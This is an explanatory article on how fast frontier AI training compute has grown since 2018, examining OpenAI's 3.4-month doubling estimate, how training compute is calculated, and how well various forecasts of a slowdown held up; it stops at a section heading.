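# How fast frontier AI training compute has grown since 2018, and whether those who forecast a stall were partly right

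## What does a 3.4-month doubling time mean, and where did the figure come from?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Almost all current AI models are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers. To train one, a computer runs examples through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the right ones, and adjusts the numbers to shrink the error, often repeating this millions of times. A larger network needs more additions and multiplications per example, and a larger set of examples needs more repetitions, so the total can differ enormously between models.

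People who study AI progress track this total because models trained with more compute have tended to perform better, and because the total can be measured. Data and better algorithms also drive progress, but they are much harder to quantify.

The figure comes from *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, which OpenAI published in May 2018. It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which means more than a tenfold increase every year. Much of the later writing on the subject either extends that trend into the future or argues that it could not last. Growth is now slower, at fivefold a year since 2020 for frontier language models, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from the research group Epoch AI. Frontier models here are those among the largest by training compute at their release. Whether growth slowed or the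 2018 figure was too high to begin with depends partly on how Amodei and Hernandez calculated it.

### Units and the formula

Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. FLOP is easily confused with FLOP/s (also written FLOPS), the number of these operations a machine performs each second. Because the totals are so large, OpenAI used a bigger unit, the petaflop/s-day, which is the work done in one day by a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second. Like the kilowatt-hour on an electricity bill, it is a rate multiplied by a time. A day has 86,400 seconds, so one petaflop/s-day is 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, which OpenAI rounded to 10^20.

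A quantity that doubles every T months doubles 12/T times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year. With a doubling time of 3.4 months, that is about 3.53 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of roughly 11.5.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in five years | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | 11.5× | about 205,000× | OpenAI's figure for 2012 to 2018 |
| 5.2 months | 5× | about 3,000× | Epoch AI's figure since 2020 |
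| 6 months | 4× | 1,024× | for comparison |
| 24 months | 1.4× | 5.7× | Moore's law |

Moore's law, in the last row, is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The five-year column shows how much a small difference in doubling time matters. After five years, compute that doubles every 3.4 months has grown by nearly 70 times as much as compute that doubles every 5.2 months. For the same reason, a small error in estimating a doubling time becomes a very large error in a forecast.

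### How to estimate a single training run

Researchers in the 2010s often did not publish how much compute they used, so Amodei and Hernandez had to work it out. They had two methods, both of which can be illustrated with AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won a 2012 contest by a wide margin and drew the field towards neural networks.

One way is to count operations. The calculation multiplies five numbers:

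(add-multiplies per forward pass) × 2 × 3 × (examples in the dataset) × (passes through the dataset)

A forward pass is one trip of one example through the network. Its cost comes in add-multiplies, each of which is two operations, hence the 2. The 3 covers the whole of training on that example, because after the forward pass the computer works backwards through the network to find out how to change each number. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, in *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models*, argued that this backward pass usually costs about twice as much as the forward one, which makes three units of work in all. For AlexNet the inputs are 0.75 billion add-multiplies, 1.2 million images and 90 passes through them. OpenAI's total is 470 × 10^15 FLOP, or 0.0054 petaflop/s-days. (The inputs as printed multiply to 486, presumably because OpenAI rounded them. Nothing hangs on the difference.)

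The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the speed of each chip, the training time, and utilisation, which is the share of a chip's theoretical top speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so utilisation is well below 100%. OpenAI typically assumed 33% for GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI training, and 17% for ordinary processors. AlexNet's creators reported training it for five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, each capable of 0.00158 petaflop/s. That gives 2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × 0.33, which OpenAI reported as 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

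The two answers for AlexNet differ by about 7%. OpenAI printed both estimates for four other systems as well:

| System | Task | Counting operations | Chips × time × utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | image recognition | 0.0054 | 0.0058 |
| Seq2Seq | translation | 0.085 | 0.093 |
| VGG | image recognition | 0.098 | 0.12 |
| DeepSpeech2 | speech recognition | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Neural Architecture Search | designing networks | 22 | 31 |

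(All figures are in petaflop/s-days.) The widest gap, for Neural Architecture Search, is a factor of about 1.4. This is reassuring, since OpenAI aimed only to be right within a factor of 2 to 3. It counted operations for most of the papers, used hardware estimates for what it called a significant minority, and checked most of its figures with the researchers who had built the systems. Both methods are still in use. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, describes them and favours counting operations where possible, because hardware estimates require a guess at utilisation.

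Some of the individual estimates are less certain than they look in the table. For Google's Neural Machine Translation system, the hardware calculation gives about 2.4 petaflop/s-days, but that was for a research version. The production model used 100 to 1,000 times more data and went through it once instead of ten times, so its training run was 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI multiplied by the geometric mean of that range, about 32, and plotted 79 petaflop/s-days. That is a sensible way to handle missing information, but it alone makes one of the higher points on the chart uncertain by a factor of three in either direction.

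The estimates also depend on what counts as one training run. The usual convention is to include only the final run and leave out failed attempts and preliminary experiments. This is hard to apply to Neural Architecture Search, a method that trains thousands of small candidate networks to find a good design. OpenAI counted all 12,800 of them. By its figures, a single candidate would have used less than 0.002 petaflop/s-days, below AlexNet. OpenAI's choice is defensible, since the search was the result that the paper reported. But the definition of a training run can change one data point by a factor of about 10,000, far more than any error in the arithmetic.

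### From fifteen points to a growth rate

The 2018 chart has 15 systems on it. It starts with AlexNet and ends with AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, two DeepMind programs that learned board games by playing against themselves. Amodei and Hernandez chose results that were fairly well known, had used a lot of compute for their time, and came with enough published detail to allow an estimate. They applied these criteria by judgement rather than using a rule such as "the five largest runs each year", and the chart is not quite a list of record-holders. For example, it includes DQN, a DeepMind system that played Atari video games, which used 0.000027 petaflop/s-days, about 1/200 as much as the earlier AlexNet.

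The chart also does not describe AI research in general. In an appendix, OpenAI listed important results that had needed little compute. One was the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which used 0.089 petaflop/s-days. *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) gives a figure of 1,860 for AlphaGo Zero, from the same year, which is about 20,000 times as much.

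To get a growth rate out of such points, one plots them on a logarithmic scale, where each step up the vertical axis multiplies compute by a fixed factor instead of adding a fixed amount. Steady exponential growth appears on this scale as a straight line. In symbols, if C is training compute and t is the date in years, then

log₂ C = a + b × t

where b is the number of doublings per year and 12/b is the doubling time in months. The standard procedure picks the a and b that make the squared vertical distances between the points and the line as small as possible in total. A system that used twice the compute the line implies counts the same whether it dates from 2012 or 2017, even though the gap in actual operations is vastly greater in the later year. OpenAI's line of best fit rises by about 3.5 doublings a year, or slightly more than one order of magnitude.

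One can check the 3.4-month figure without fitting a trend line. Dividing AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days by AlexNet's 0.0054 or 0.0058 gives an increase of between 320,000-fold and 345,000-fold, consistent with the more than 300,000-fold increase OpenAI reported. That is about 18 doublings in a little over five years, or about one every 3.4 months.

The 3.4-month figure is probably too uncertain to justify its decimal place, mainly because it comes from a small, hand-picked sample. Errors in the individual estimates matter less. If AlphaGo Zero's true compute were a third of the estimate, the end-to-end doubling time would lengthen by only about 9%, to 3.7 months, because a factor of three is small beside a factor of 300,000. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) fitted a single line through 31 notable systems from the same period,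 September 2012 to December 2017, and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's result. But its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which is anything from 19-fold to less than fourfold growth a year. Its sample includes many ordinary-sized models, so it has more scatter than a chart of only the largest runs would. OpenAI published no interval, but its uncertainty was probably not small either, because it had only 15 points and AlphaGo Zero, far above most of its contemporaries, was at the end of the line, where it has the most influence on the slope.

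OpenAI first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months and later corrected it to 3.4. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018), published the day after OpenAI's post, preserves the original wording, which gave 3.5 months in the text and 3.43 in the chart caption. OpenAI also changed the doubling period it used for Moore's law from 18 months to two years, which lowered the growth Moore's law would have produced over the same years from 12-fold to sevenfold. Neither correction affects the substance, but the first explains why sources from 2018 quote 3.5 months and later ones 3.4.

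### Why the runs grew

OpenAI divided the history into four periods. Before 2012, few researchers used GPUs for machine learning. From 2012 to 2014, most of the results on the chart used one to eight GPUs, each rated at 1 to 2 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 operations a second), for a total of 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days. From 2014 to 2016, the large runs used 10 to 100 GPUs rated at 5 to 10 teraflop/s each, for a total of 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Larger runs had little benefit at the time because the usual way of sharing the work, splitting the training examples among the chips, gave diminishing returns.

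In 2016 and 2017 researchers found ways around this, at least for some applications. They processed much larger batches of examples at once, so that more chips could share each step. They trained many candidate networks side by side and had programs generate their own training data by playing large numbers of games in parallel. Google's TPUs, which are chips built specifically for neural networks, also helped, as did faster connections between chips.

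OpenAI attributed the trend partly to better chips, but mainly to researchers, who kept finding ways to spread a run over more chips and were willing to pay for them. Its own ranges roughly support this. Between 2012–14 and 2014–16, the number of chips per run rose about tenfold and the speed of each chip about fivefold, while compute per run rose about a hundredfold. The source of the growth matters for any forecast, because faster chips don't cost proportionately more, whereas ten times as many chips cost about ten times as much.

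Hernandez later explained more fully why spending took off when it did, in an interview published by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (Koehler, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He credited AlexNet, which he said ran on "approximately somebody's souped-up gaming rig". Earlier neural networks had never worked well enough to make anyone want to keep increasing the investment, but AlexNet made commercial uses look likely. Compute could then increase faster than the number of researchers, because a new researcher needs years to complete a doctorate, while plenty of suitable chips were already in cloud data centres and gaming computers and could be switched to AI.

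The first several tenfold increases therefore seem to have been unusually easy, though Hernandez did not put it this way. The starting point was a researcher's two graphics cards, and a large company can easily afford a hundred times as much compute.

In 2019 OpenAI added older systems to the analysis, ten by the count of Sevilla and colleagues, going back to the perceptron of 1959, an early ancestor of the neural network. The estimates for these systems are rougher, intended only to give the right order of magnitude. They show compute doubling about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. The data show little effect from the "AI winters", when funding and enthusiasm collapsed. The 300,000-fold growth in the five years after AlexNet would have taken about 36 years at the earlier two-year doubling time.

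OpenAI wrote that it was difficult to draw a strong conclusion from this data alone, but thought the slow pace before 2012 was probably due to limits on how much compute researchers could use and how much they were willing to spend. The addendum is fairly convincing evidence that the growth rate changed around 2012, since a drop in doubling time from 24 months to about 4 is too large for even order-of-magnitude errors to explain. But the most recent systems on the 2019 chart are still AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, so the addendum contains no evidence about whether the fast trend continued after 2017.

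### What OpenAI expected to happen next

The 2018 post briefly discusses the future, and does so more carefully than many later citations suggest. OpenAI gave several reasons the trend might continue. Many startups were designing AI chips, and some claimed that large gains in efficiency were one or two years away. OpenAI thought that several of the new techniques for using chips in parallel could be combined to multiply their gains. It also thought there was room to spend much more, because it believed the largest runs used hardware that had cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Companies were already using most of their neural-network compute to run finished models rather than train new ones, so they could repurpose those chips or afford to buy far more. With enough economic incentive, the trend could continue for "several more years".

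OpenAI acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. It added that the world spent a trillion dollars a year on computer hardware, so absolute limits were still far away. But if compute grew tenfold a year and chips got no cheaper, spending would rise from $5 million to $1 trillion, a factor of 200,000, in a little over five years.

OpenAI concluded that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term". This is a weak claim, with no probability or date. It warns only against being confident that the trend would stop, so someone who gave it a one-in-three chance of continuing could have agreed with it. In the 2019 addendum, OpenAI similarly described itself as very uncertain about the future but saw many reasons why the trend could continue.

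Greg Brockman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief technology officer, went further when he testified before two subcommittees of the House science committee on 26 June 2018, six weeks after the post. According to the House transcript, he described the 300,000-fold increase and said "we expect this to continue for the next five years", using only proven hardware and without assuming breakthroughs such as quantum or optical computing. He compared the growth to a phone battery's life increasing from one day to 800 years, and then to 100 million years five years later.

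Going from 800 years to 100 million is a 125,000-fold increase, close to what a 3.5-month doubling time produces in five years. Applied to AlphaGo Zero, that increase implies a training run of roughly 2 × 10^28 FLOP by the middle of 2023. Brockman did not state this figure, but it follows from his testimony, which is one of the few forecasts of continued growth with both a rate and a date.

Brockman was less firm at other points. Later in the hearing, answering a question about how soon human-level AI might arrive, he spoke of the next five years "as long as this hardware growth is happening", which sounds more like a condition than a prediction. In his written statement, *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, he says that OpenAI expects the trend to continue, but gives no period. He mentions five years separately, claiming only that existing technology leaves room for "substantial increases in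 compute each year" over that period or longer. Doubling every year would satisfy that claim, so the written version is a much easier forecast to meet than the spoken one. The spoken version apparently wasn't a slip, though. VentureBeat reported that at its own conference a year later, Brockman repeated the phone-battery comparison and said that compute had grown tenfold each year since 2012.

Ryan Carey took the spoken forecast literally and doubted it. Two weeks after the hearing, he quoted it in a footnote on the AI Impacts site and called it "a bold prediction according to my models". He calculated that private companies would be unable to afford to continue the trend by the end of the five years.

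## Who said the growth would stop, and what exactly did each commit to?

A stall forecast is a prediction that growth in AI training compute will soon slow sharply or stop. Most are rate forecasts, which are predictions only that growth will slow. A ceiling forecast is the stronger prediction that training runs will not exceed a given size or cost. The two are easy to confuse, but a rate forecast can come true while training runs keep getting much larger. If growth falls from 11.5-fold to fivefold a year, the largest run will still be about 3,000 times bigger after five years.

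### How long could anyone afford it?

Carey published the earliest detailed stall forecast in July 2018, eight weeks after OpenAI's post. The cost of a training run is its compute multiplied by the price per unit of compute. Given how fast compute and its price are changing, what the largest run costs today and the most anyone could spend, one can work out when the largest run would exceed that limit.

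For the growth of compute, Carey used OpenAI's original 3.5-month doubling time, which means a tenfold increase every 0.97 years. Prices were falling much more slowly. Over the previous quarter-century the price of a given amount of computing had dropped tenfold about every 4 years, but the recent trend was closer to 12, and he used the two as a range. If compute grows tenfold every a years and its price falls tenfold every p years, the cost of the largest run grows tenfold every

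1 / (1/a − 1/p)

years. With a = 0.97, this gives 1.05 years when p is 12 and 1.28 years when p is 4. Carey's own figures are a little longer, 1.1 and 1.4 years, because of a slip in a footnote. (He subtracted the price trend from 0.97, the number of years per tenfold increase, when he needed 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year.) The slip makes his deadlines between three and ten months too late.

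Carey put the cost of the largest experiment, AlphaGo Zero, at about $10 million. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had said that the hardware cost as much as $35 million, but other projects used it too. At public cloud prices, the final run would also have cost about $35 million. Carey guessed that Google's internal costs were a tenth of that, which gave him roughly $3 million for the final run and $3 million to $10 million for the whole experiment, including the work leading up to it. His starting cost therefore covers more than OpenAI's compute figure does. Starting from $3 million instead would make every deadline seven to nine months later.

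Carey then set an upper limit on spending. Amazon and Google had research and development budgets of $22.6 billion and $16.6 billion, so he assumed that a company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment. The US government had spent around 1% of annual gross domestic product (GDP) on the Manhattan Project and about 0.5% on NASA during the Apollo programme. Carey assumed it could again spend 1%, or $200 billion. An increase from $10 million to $20 billion is 2,000-fold, or 3.3 tenfold increases, each taking 1.1 to 1.4 years.

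| Who pays | Limit for one experiment | Carey's answer | With the slip corrected | Carey's answer, counted from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest technology companies | $20 billion | 3.7–4.6 years | 3.5–4.2 years | spring 2022 to early 2023 |
| US government | $200 billion | 4.9–6.0 years | 4.5–5.5 years | mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| US government, with compute 1,000 times cheaper | $200 billion | 8.2–10.2 years | 7.7–9.3 years | late 2026 to late 2028 |

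In the text, Carey rounded these to 3.5–4.5 years for companies and 5–6 for the government, and concluded that the trend could last "at most 3.5-10 years". The 10-year figure requires specialised chips that make compute 1,000 times cheaper on top of the usual fall in prices. He considered this possible but did not predict it.

It's unclear whether to count Carey's forecast from July 2018, when he wrote it, or from October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero, his starting point, came out. Counting from October 2017 makes every date nine months earlier. *On AI and Compute*, a March 2019 forum post replying to Carey, used the earlier start and gave companies roughly two and a half more years, until about autumn 2021.

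Carey stressed that his figures are upper bounds and that the trend might halt sooner, suddenly or gradually, for instance if AI research turned out to be less useful economically than people expected. His limits are also generous, since a company that spent $20 billion on one experiment would have little or nothing left for other research. He claimed only that compute could not keep doubling every 3.5 months beyond about 2028, or beyond early 2023 with private money alone, unless hardware became dramatically cheaper. He did not predict that the doubling would last until 2022. He allowed one exception, an economy that grew tenfold or more each year. He said little about what would follow the break, only that Moore's law might let the largest experiments keep growing slowly.

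At the near end of the range, Carey's trend line reaches about 13 million petaflop/s-days of compute, or 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP (about 6 × 10^26 after correcting the slip). He expected a company to run out of money at a training run of this size if prices fell slowly. This limit rises over time because $20 billion buys more compute every year.

Carey's deadlines depend far more on the growth rate than on his dollar limits. If the limits were ten times too low, the deadlines would be only 1.1 to 1.4 years later. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* repeated his calculation in 2022 with a doubling time of six months and found that the trend could last another 8, 12 or 18 years, depending on how fast computing became cheaper. It gave the 8-year case a weight of 75%, which puts the most likely end of fast growth around 2030, though Epoch AI called these figures projections, not predictions. *Trends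 in the dollar training cost of machine learning*, a later study of spending, projected that a training run would cost $233 billion by 2032 if costs kept growing at their past rate. Its best guess, which allowed for slower growth, was 2040. Carey's trend line reached a similar sum by 2024 at the latest.

### Diminishing returns, and a warning from Facebook

Ben Garfinkel, like Carey, was a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, Garfinkel (2018) pointed out that OpenAI's chart, which many people had read as a reason to expect very capable AI sooner, could just as easily be read as a reason to expect it later. Observers already knew how much AI had improved since 2012. If that improvement had taken far more compute than they realised, then each increase in compute had produced less improvement than they thought.

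Someone who assumed that compute had followed Moore's law would have credited the progress of those years to fewer than three doublings. There had been roughly 18, so each doubling had produced about a sixth as much progress as that person would have thought. Garfinkel added that people had overestimated how long the growth could last, because an input that grows this fast will reach its limits sooner. He noted that researchers in other fields usually treat rapidly rising inputs as bad news. Drug companies, for example, worry that their research spending has grown exponentially while new drugs have arrived at a steady rate.

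*On AI and Compute* disputed part of this. It treated capability as the product of compute and algorithm quality. If compute is higher than people believed, either the algorithms are worse or the systems are more capable than they had seemed, and nobody can measure capability precisely enough to rule out the second. The paper conceded, though, that Garfinkel was probably right about the default, and the two agreed about the end of the compute trend.

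Garfinkel's forecast is imprecise. He expected "progress to slow down pretty soon", meaning progress in what AI systems can do. His argument assumes that compute growth will slow, and for that he cited Carey, who in Garfinkel's summary expected the trend to meet physical and financial limits "within the decade". That could mean by 2020 or by 2028, and only the second matches Carey's range. Garfinkel gave no growth rate or cost of his own, and he made the forecast conditional on no major changes to the status quo. It is better to treat his post as an argument about what a slowdown would mean than as a second, independent forecast of one.

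Jérôme Pesenti, Facebook's vice-president for AI, was in a better position than either of them to know what a large company would pay. VentureBeat's *Facebook VP AI has a compute dependency problem* (2019) reported his remarks at a conference in July 2019. Pesenti cited OpenAI's finding of tenfold annual growth and said "you cannot keep pace with 10 times a year". He expected companies to keep using more compute and benefiting from it, "but it will go slower". He was forecasting that growth would fall below tenfold a year, and he gave no date, though he seems to have meant the near future.

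Pesenti also described the most compute that companies like Facebook and Google could afford for one experiment, and said "we are reaching that already". Taken literally, this caps spending per experiment at about its 2019 level. Compute could then grow only as fast as it became cheaper, which on Carey's two price trends means 1.2-fold to 1.8-fold a year. That is a much bolder claim than "slower than tenfold", and he gave no dollar figure to test it against. He mainly argued that companies would need better software and better use of hardware, because they could not keep buying more. As an example of this approach, VentureBeat cited Pluribus, a poker program that Facebook had helped to develop and that cost about $150 in cloud computing to train.

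### A trend line that passes GDP

By 2022 the price of compute was a common worry. In 2020, Neil Thompson and colleagues had written about the computational limits of deep learning, and OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that needed one of the largest computing systems in the world. Lohn and Musser (2022) asked how much longer the OpenAI trend could last in *AI and Compute*, a policy paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They used the corrected 3.4-month doubling time and 2022 cloud prices.

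A Google TPU v3 running at its advertised top speed would take about 57 hours to do one petaflop/s-day of work, and renting it for that long cost about $450. At that price, the roughly 3,600 petaflop/s-days used to train GPT-3 would cost $1.65 million. This assumes 100% utilisation, and Lohn and Musser thought $4.6 million was more accurate, but they kept the low price to avoid exaggerating how quickly costs would rise.

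When GPT-3 was released, OpenAI's trend line implied a much larger model, trained with 20,000 petaflop/s-days of compute. By the end of 2021, the line had reached just over a million petaflop/s-days, which would have cost more than $450 million. If the trend continued, the cost would double every 3.4 months and soon exceed that of some of the most expensive scientific projects in history.

| Comparison | Cost | When the trend line reaches it |
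|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, as the same share of GDP | about $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | a year's entire output | June 2026 |

These dates assume that compute doesn't get any cheaper, and Lohn and Musser had some reason to assume that. Amazon had not changed its prices for cloud GPUs since at least 2017. Nvidia's A100 chip of 2020 offered only 5% more operations per dollar than its 2017 predecessor at standard precision. Newer chips did train models two to three times faster, but only by using less precise numbers, and precision can only be reduced so far. Even if compute did get cheaper, the dates would change little. The trend line would reach US GDP in November 2026 instead of June if compute per dollar doubled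 every four years, and in May 2027 if it doubled every two.

A tenfold error in the price would move these dates by less than a year, because compute grows tenfold every 11 months at this rate. But the dates hold only if compute follows the 3.4-month trend line. If it had instead doubled every six months from GPT-3's actual size, at constant prices, the largest run would cost as much as the Higgs search in late 2026, three and a half years later than in the table. Lohn and Musser's calculation is therefore very strong evidence that growth at the old rate had to end soon, but much weaker evidence about how far slower growth could go.

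Lohn and Musser made a similar calculation for the supply of chips. Manufacturers had shipped 123 million GPUs in the second quarter of 2021, and Nvidia's 15% share implied that it shipped about 75 million a year. Data centres accounted for 37% of Nvidia's revenue, so they assumed that 37% of its chips, or 28 million, went to data centres. Nvidia reportedly had 80% of that market, which brought the total for all makers to about 35 million a year. If the trend continued, by December 2025 training a single model would require every such chip in every cloud data centre for three years, the normal working life of a chip.

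The 35 million figure is probably far too high, as they acknowledged, because data-centre chips cost more than gaming chips and so make up a smaller share of units than of revenue. A lower figure would make the limit arrive sooner. Even if the supply were ten times their estimate, the limit would arrive by December 2026.

Lohn and Musser's remaining reason was the difficulty of parallelisation. If only the training examples are split among the chips, each chip must hold a full copy of the network, and the largest models no longer fit on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing NLG, a language model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in 2021, took up 280 GPUs. The developers spread its layers over 35 servers and split every layer across eight GPUs. The chips must constantly pass results to one another, and at large scale this traffic can delay the whole training run. Lohn and Musser called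 managing it arguably the main obstacle to larger models, but they gave no number or date for this limit, as they had for money and chips.

Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend should break "within two to three years at the latest", meaning by about January 2025, and "certainly well before 2026". They added "if it hasn't done so already", and had some evidence that it had. GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute that the trend implied. Nvidia had estimated that training a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days, and even if such a model had come out in October 2021, it would have been a year behind the trend. Yet Lohn and Musser also wrote that the 3.4-month doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted" up to GPT-3. These statements are closer than they sound, since a model with a fifth of the expected compute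 is only about eight months late at that rate. But it is unclear whether they were predicting a break or reporting one that had already happened.

They predicted that growth would "probably slow rather than end abruptly", but gave no figure for the slower rate. They estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with 100 times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days and cost about $200 million. A model with 100 trillion parameters would cost over $2 billion, which they considered well within the means of a national government. In *Scaling AI*, Lohn (2023) later called it unlikely that anyone could train a model large enough to continue the trend of the 2010s.

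Lohn and Musser expected growth in compute to slow. They reasoned that better algorithms would have to make up for some of the lost growth, and that only skilled people can produce them. They therefore advised the US government to invest in talented researchers instead of simply trying to outspend rivals on compute. They recommended more spending on AI education and more visas for foreign AI researchers. They also wanted the planned National AI Research Resource, a public scheme to support AI researchers, to provide technical training as well as computing time.

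Whether governments should move money from chips to people depends on how much compute growth slows, which Lohn and Musser did not estimate. By their paper's figures, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 25 between 2012 and 2018, or about 1.7-fold a year. Compute growth could slow from more than tenfold a year to fivefold and still be much faster than that improvement in algorithms.

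### Electricity and building time

Two years later, forecasters had begun to worry about power supply. In *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, Riché (2024) argued that the number of GPUs used to train the best models would grow significantly more slowly right after GPT-5, the expected successor to OpenAI's GPT-4.

Riché assumed that each GPU needs about one kilowatt, including overheads. He estimated that GPT-4 had used 15,000 to 25,000 GPUs, or 15 to 25 megawatts, which many existing data centres could supply. He assumed that GPT-5 would use ten times as many GPUs, which would need about 250 megawatts. The largest data centre he knew of consumed 150. Another tenfold increase, for GPT-6, would need 2.5 gigawatts, as much as two and a half nuclear power plants produce.

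He supposed that a site of this size might take four years to build, partly because OpenAI and Microsoft seemed to be planning a $100 billion data centre for 2028, enough for about three million of Nvidia's newest GPUs. A tenfold increase over four years is only 1.8-fold a year. Riché estimated that investment had grown 2.8-fold a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and guessed that the growth had been tenfold since.

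To get the total effect, Riché multiplied this by the yearly gains from better hardware (1.3-fold) and better software (1.7-fold). The result is fourfold yearly growth after GPT-5, compared with 22-fold on his guess for the period leading up to it, or 6.2-fold at the older rate of investment. So the predicted slowdown is drastic or fairly mild, depending on which earlier period is used for comparison. Software gains don't add operations, so they don't count towards training compute. Without them, growth after GPT-5 would be about 2.3-fold a year on his numbers, a doubling time of ten months.

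Riché gave his forecast a probability of only 33%, though the post's title sounds more confident. He thought GPT-5 might be smaller than he had assumed or use its hardware more efficiently, competition might drive companies to build faster, and they might spread one training run over several data centres. The last possibility turned out to be the forecast's weak point, because a company that can divide a run between sites does not need 2.5 gigawatts in one place. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that training across several sites was close to a solved problem, and quoted Google's statement that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way.

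Riché then cut his probability to 15%. When another reader objected to saying that something will happen when its probability is below 50%, he agreed that the title was "clearly an overstatement" and considered marking the claim as retracted. Citing the title alone reverses his view, because he thought the slowdown unlikely. His deadline also depends on which model OpenAI calls GPT-5. If that model used far fewer than 250,000 GPUs, the power shortage he described would come later.

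Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from 2025, argues more generally that growth will slow because larger projects take longer to build. A company can rent enough chips for a small run almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data centre for hundreds of thousands takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year. Investors want to see what one generation of models earns before they pay for the next, so these delays slow growth. If OpenAI's compute kept growing at its recent rate of 2.2-fold a year, it would be worth a trillion dollars around 2030. Epoch AI estimated that the delays would push this back to about 2035.

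That forecast mainly concerns the total stock of chips a company has. Epoch AI thought that training runs might keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years, because companies could devote a larger share of their chips to training, but that growth would eventually have to slow. It also acknowledged that lead times can shrink, as when xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years.

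### The forecasts side by side

| Author | Date | Quantity | Deadline | Threshold | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey | July 2018 | Compute in the largest experiment | At most 3.5–10 years; 3.5–4.5 for companies | A 3.5-month doubling time; $20 billion (companies) or $200 billion (government) | Costs outgrow budgets |
| Garfinkel | December 2018 | Progress in AI capabilities, with compute as a premise | "Pretty soon" | None | Lower returns on compute than people had assumed; unsustainable growth |
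| Pesenti, in VentureBeat | July 2019 | Compute that companies use | None | Tenfold growth a year | Companies near the most they can afford |
| Lohn and Musser | January 2022 | Compute in the largest training run | Two to three years, and well before 2026 | A 3.4-month doubling time | Cost, chip supply, parallelisation |
| Riché | April 2024 | Number of GPUs used to train the best models | Directly after GPT-5 | "Significantly" slower; 1.8-fold a year in his example | Electricity and time to build data centres |
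| Epoch AI | 2025 | A company's stock of compute, and later its training runs | Soon for the stock; after one to two more years for training runs | 2.2-fold a year for the stock; fivefold for training runs | Longer lead times and cautious investors |

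## What growth rate did later studies find?

Carey, Lohn and Musser all extrapolated from a trend that OpenAI had fitted to 15 systems. In February 2022, a month after Lohn and Musser's paper, Sevilla and colleagues published a dataset of 123 systems going back to 1952 and found that training compute had grown a little over fourfold a year since 2010. In May 2024, Sevilla and Roldán repeated the analysis for Epoch AI with more than three times as many recent models and recommended summarizing the growth as four to five times a year. Both rates are less than half of OpenAI's 11.5-fold a year.

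Part of the difference comes from the later years the newer studies include, and the rest comes from which models they count. Among the later estimates, the choice of models alone can change the growth rate from about twofold a year to nearly tenfold.

### Three trends instead of one

Sevilla and colleagues studied "milestone" systems, which had to learn from data, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art. Each system also had to be notable in at least one way, such as having more than 1,000 citations or clear historical importance. These criteria were harder to apply to systems from 2020 onwards, so the researchers used their own judgement for those. They then dropped a handful of systems that had used very little compute for their time, often from new areas such as poker, and fitted a trend line to each of three groups.

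Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months (95% interval 17.0 to 29.3, from 19 systems), close to Moore's law and equivalent to 1.5-fold growth per year. From 2010 to 2022, the training compute of 72 "regular-scale" models doubled every 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0), or grew 4.3-fold per year. For 16 "large-scale" models, starting with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, it doubled every 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1), or grew 2.3-fold per year.

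To get the intervals, Sevilla and colleagues resampled their list of systems at random 1,000 times, leaving some out and counting others twice, and refitted the line each time. They also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2, because their two estimation methods tended to differ by about a factor of two. The intervals therefore allow for imprecise compute estimates and for chance in which systems were included, but not for bias in how the researchers chose them.

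Oddly, training compute grew more slowly for the largest models (2.3-fold a year) than for ordinary ones (4.3-fold a year). By early 2022 the large-scale line was about 40 times higher than the regular-scale line, so at these rates ordinary models would catch up in about six years and then overtake the largest ones. That is impossible by definition, so at least one of the rates had to change.

### Two groups, sorted by eye

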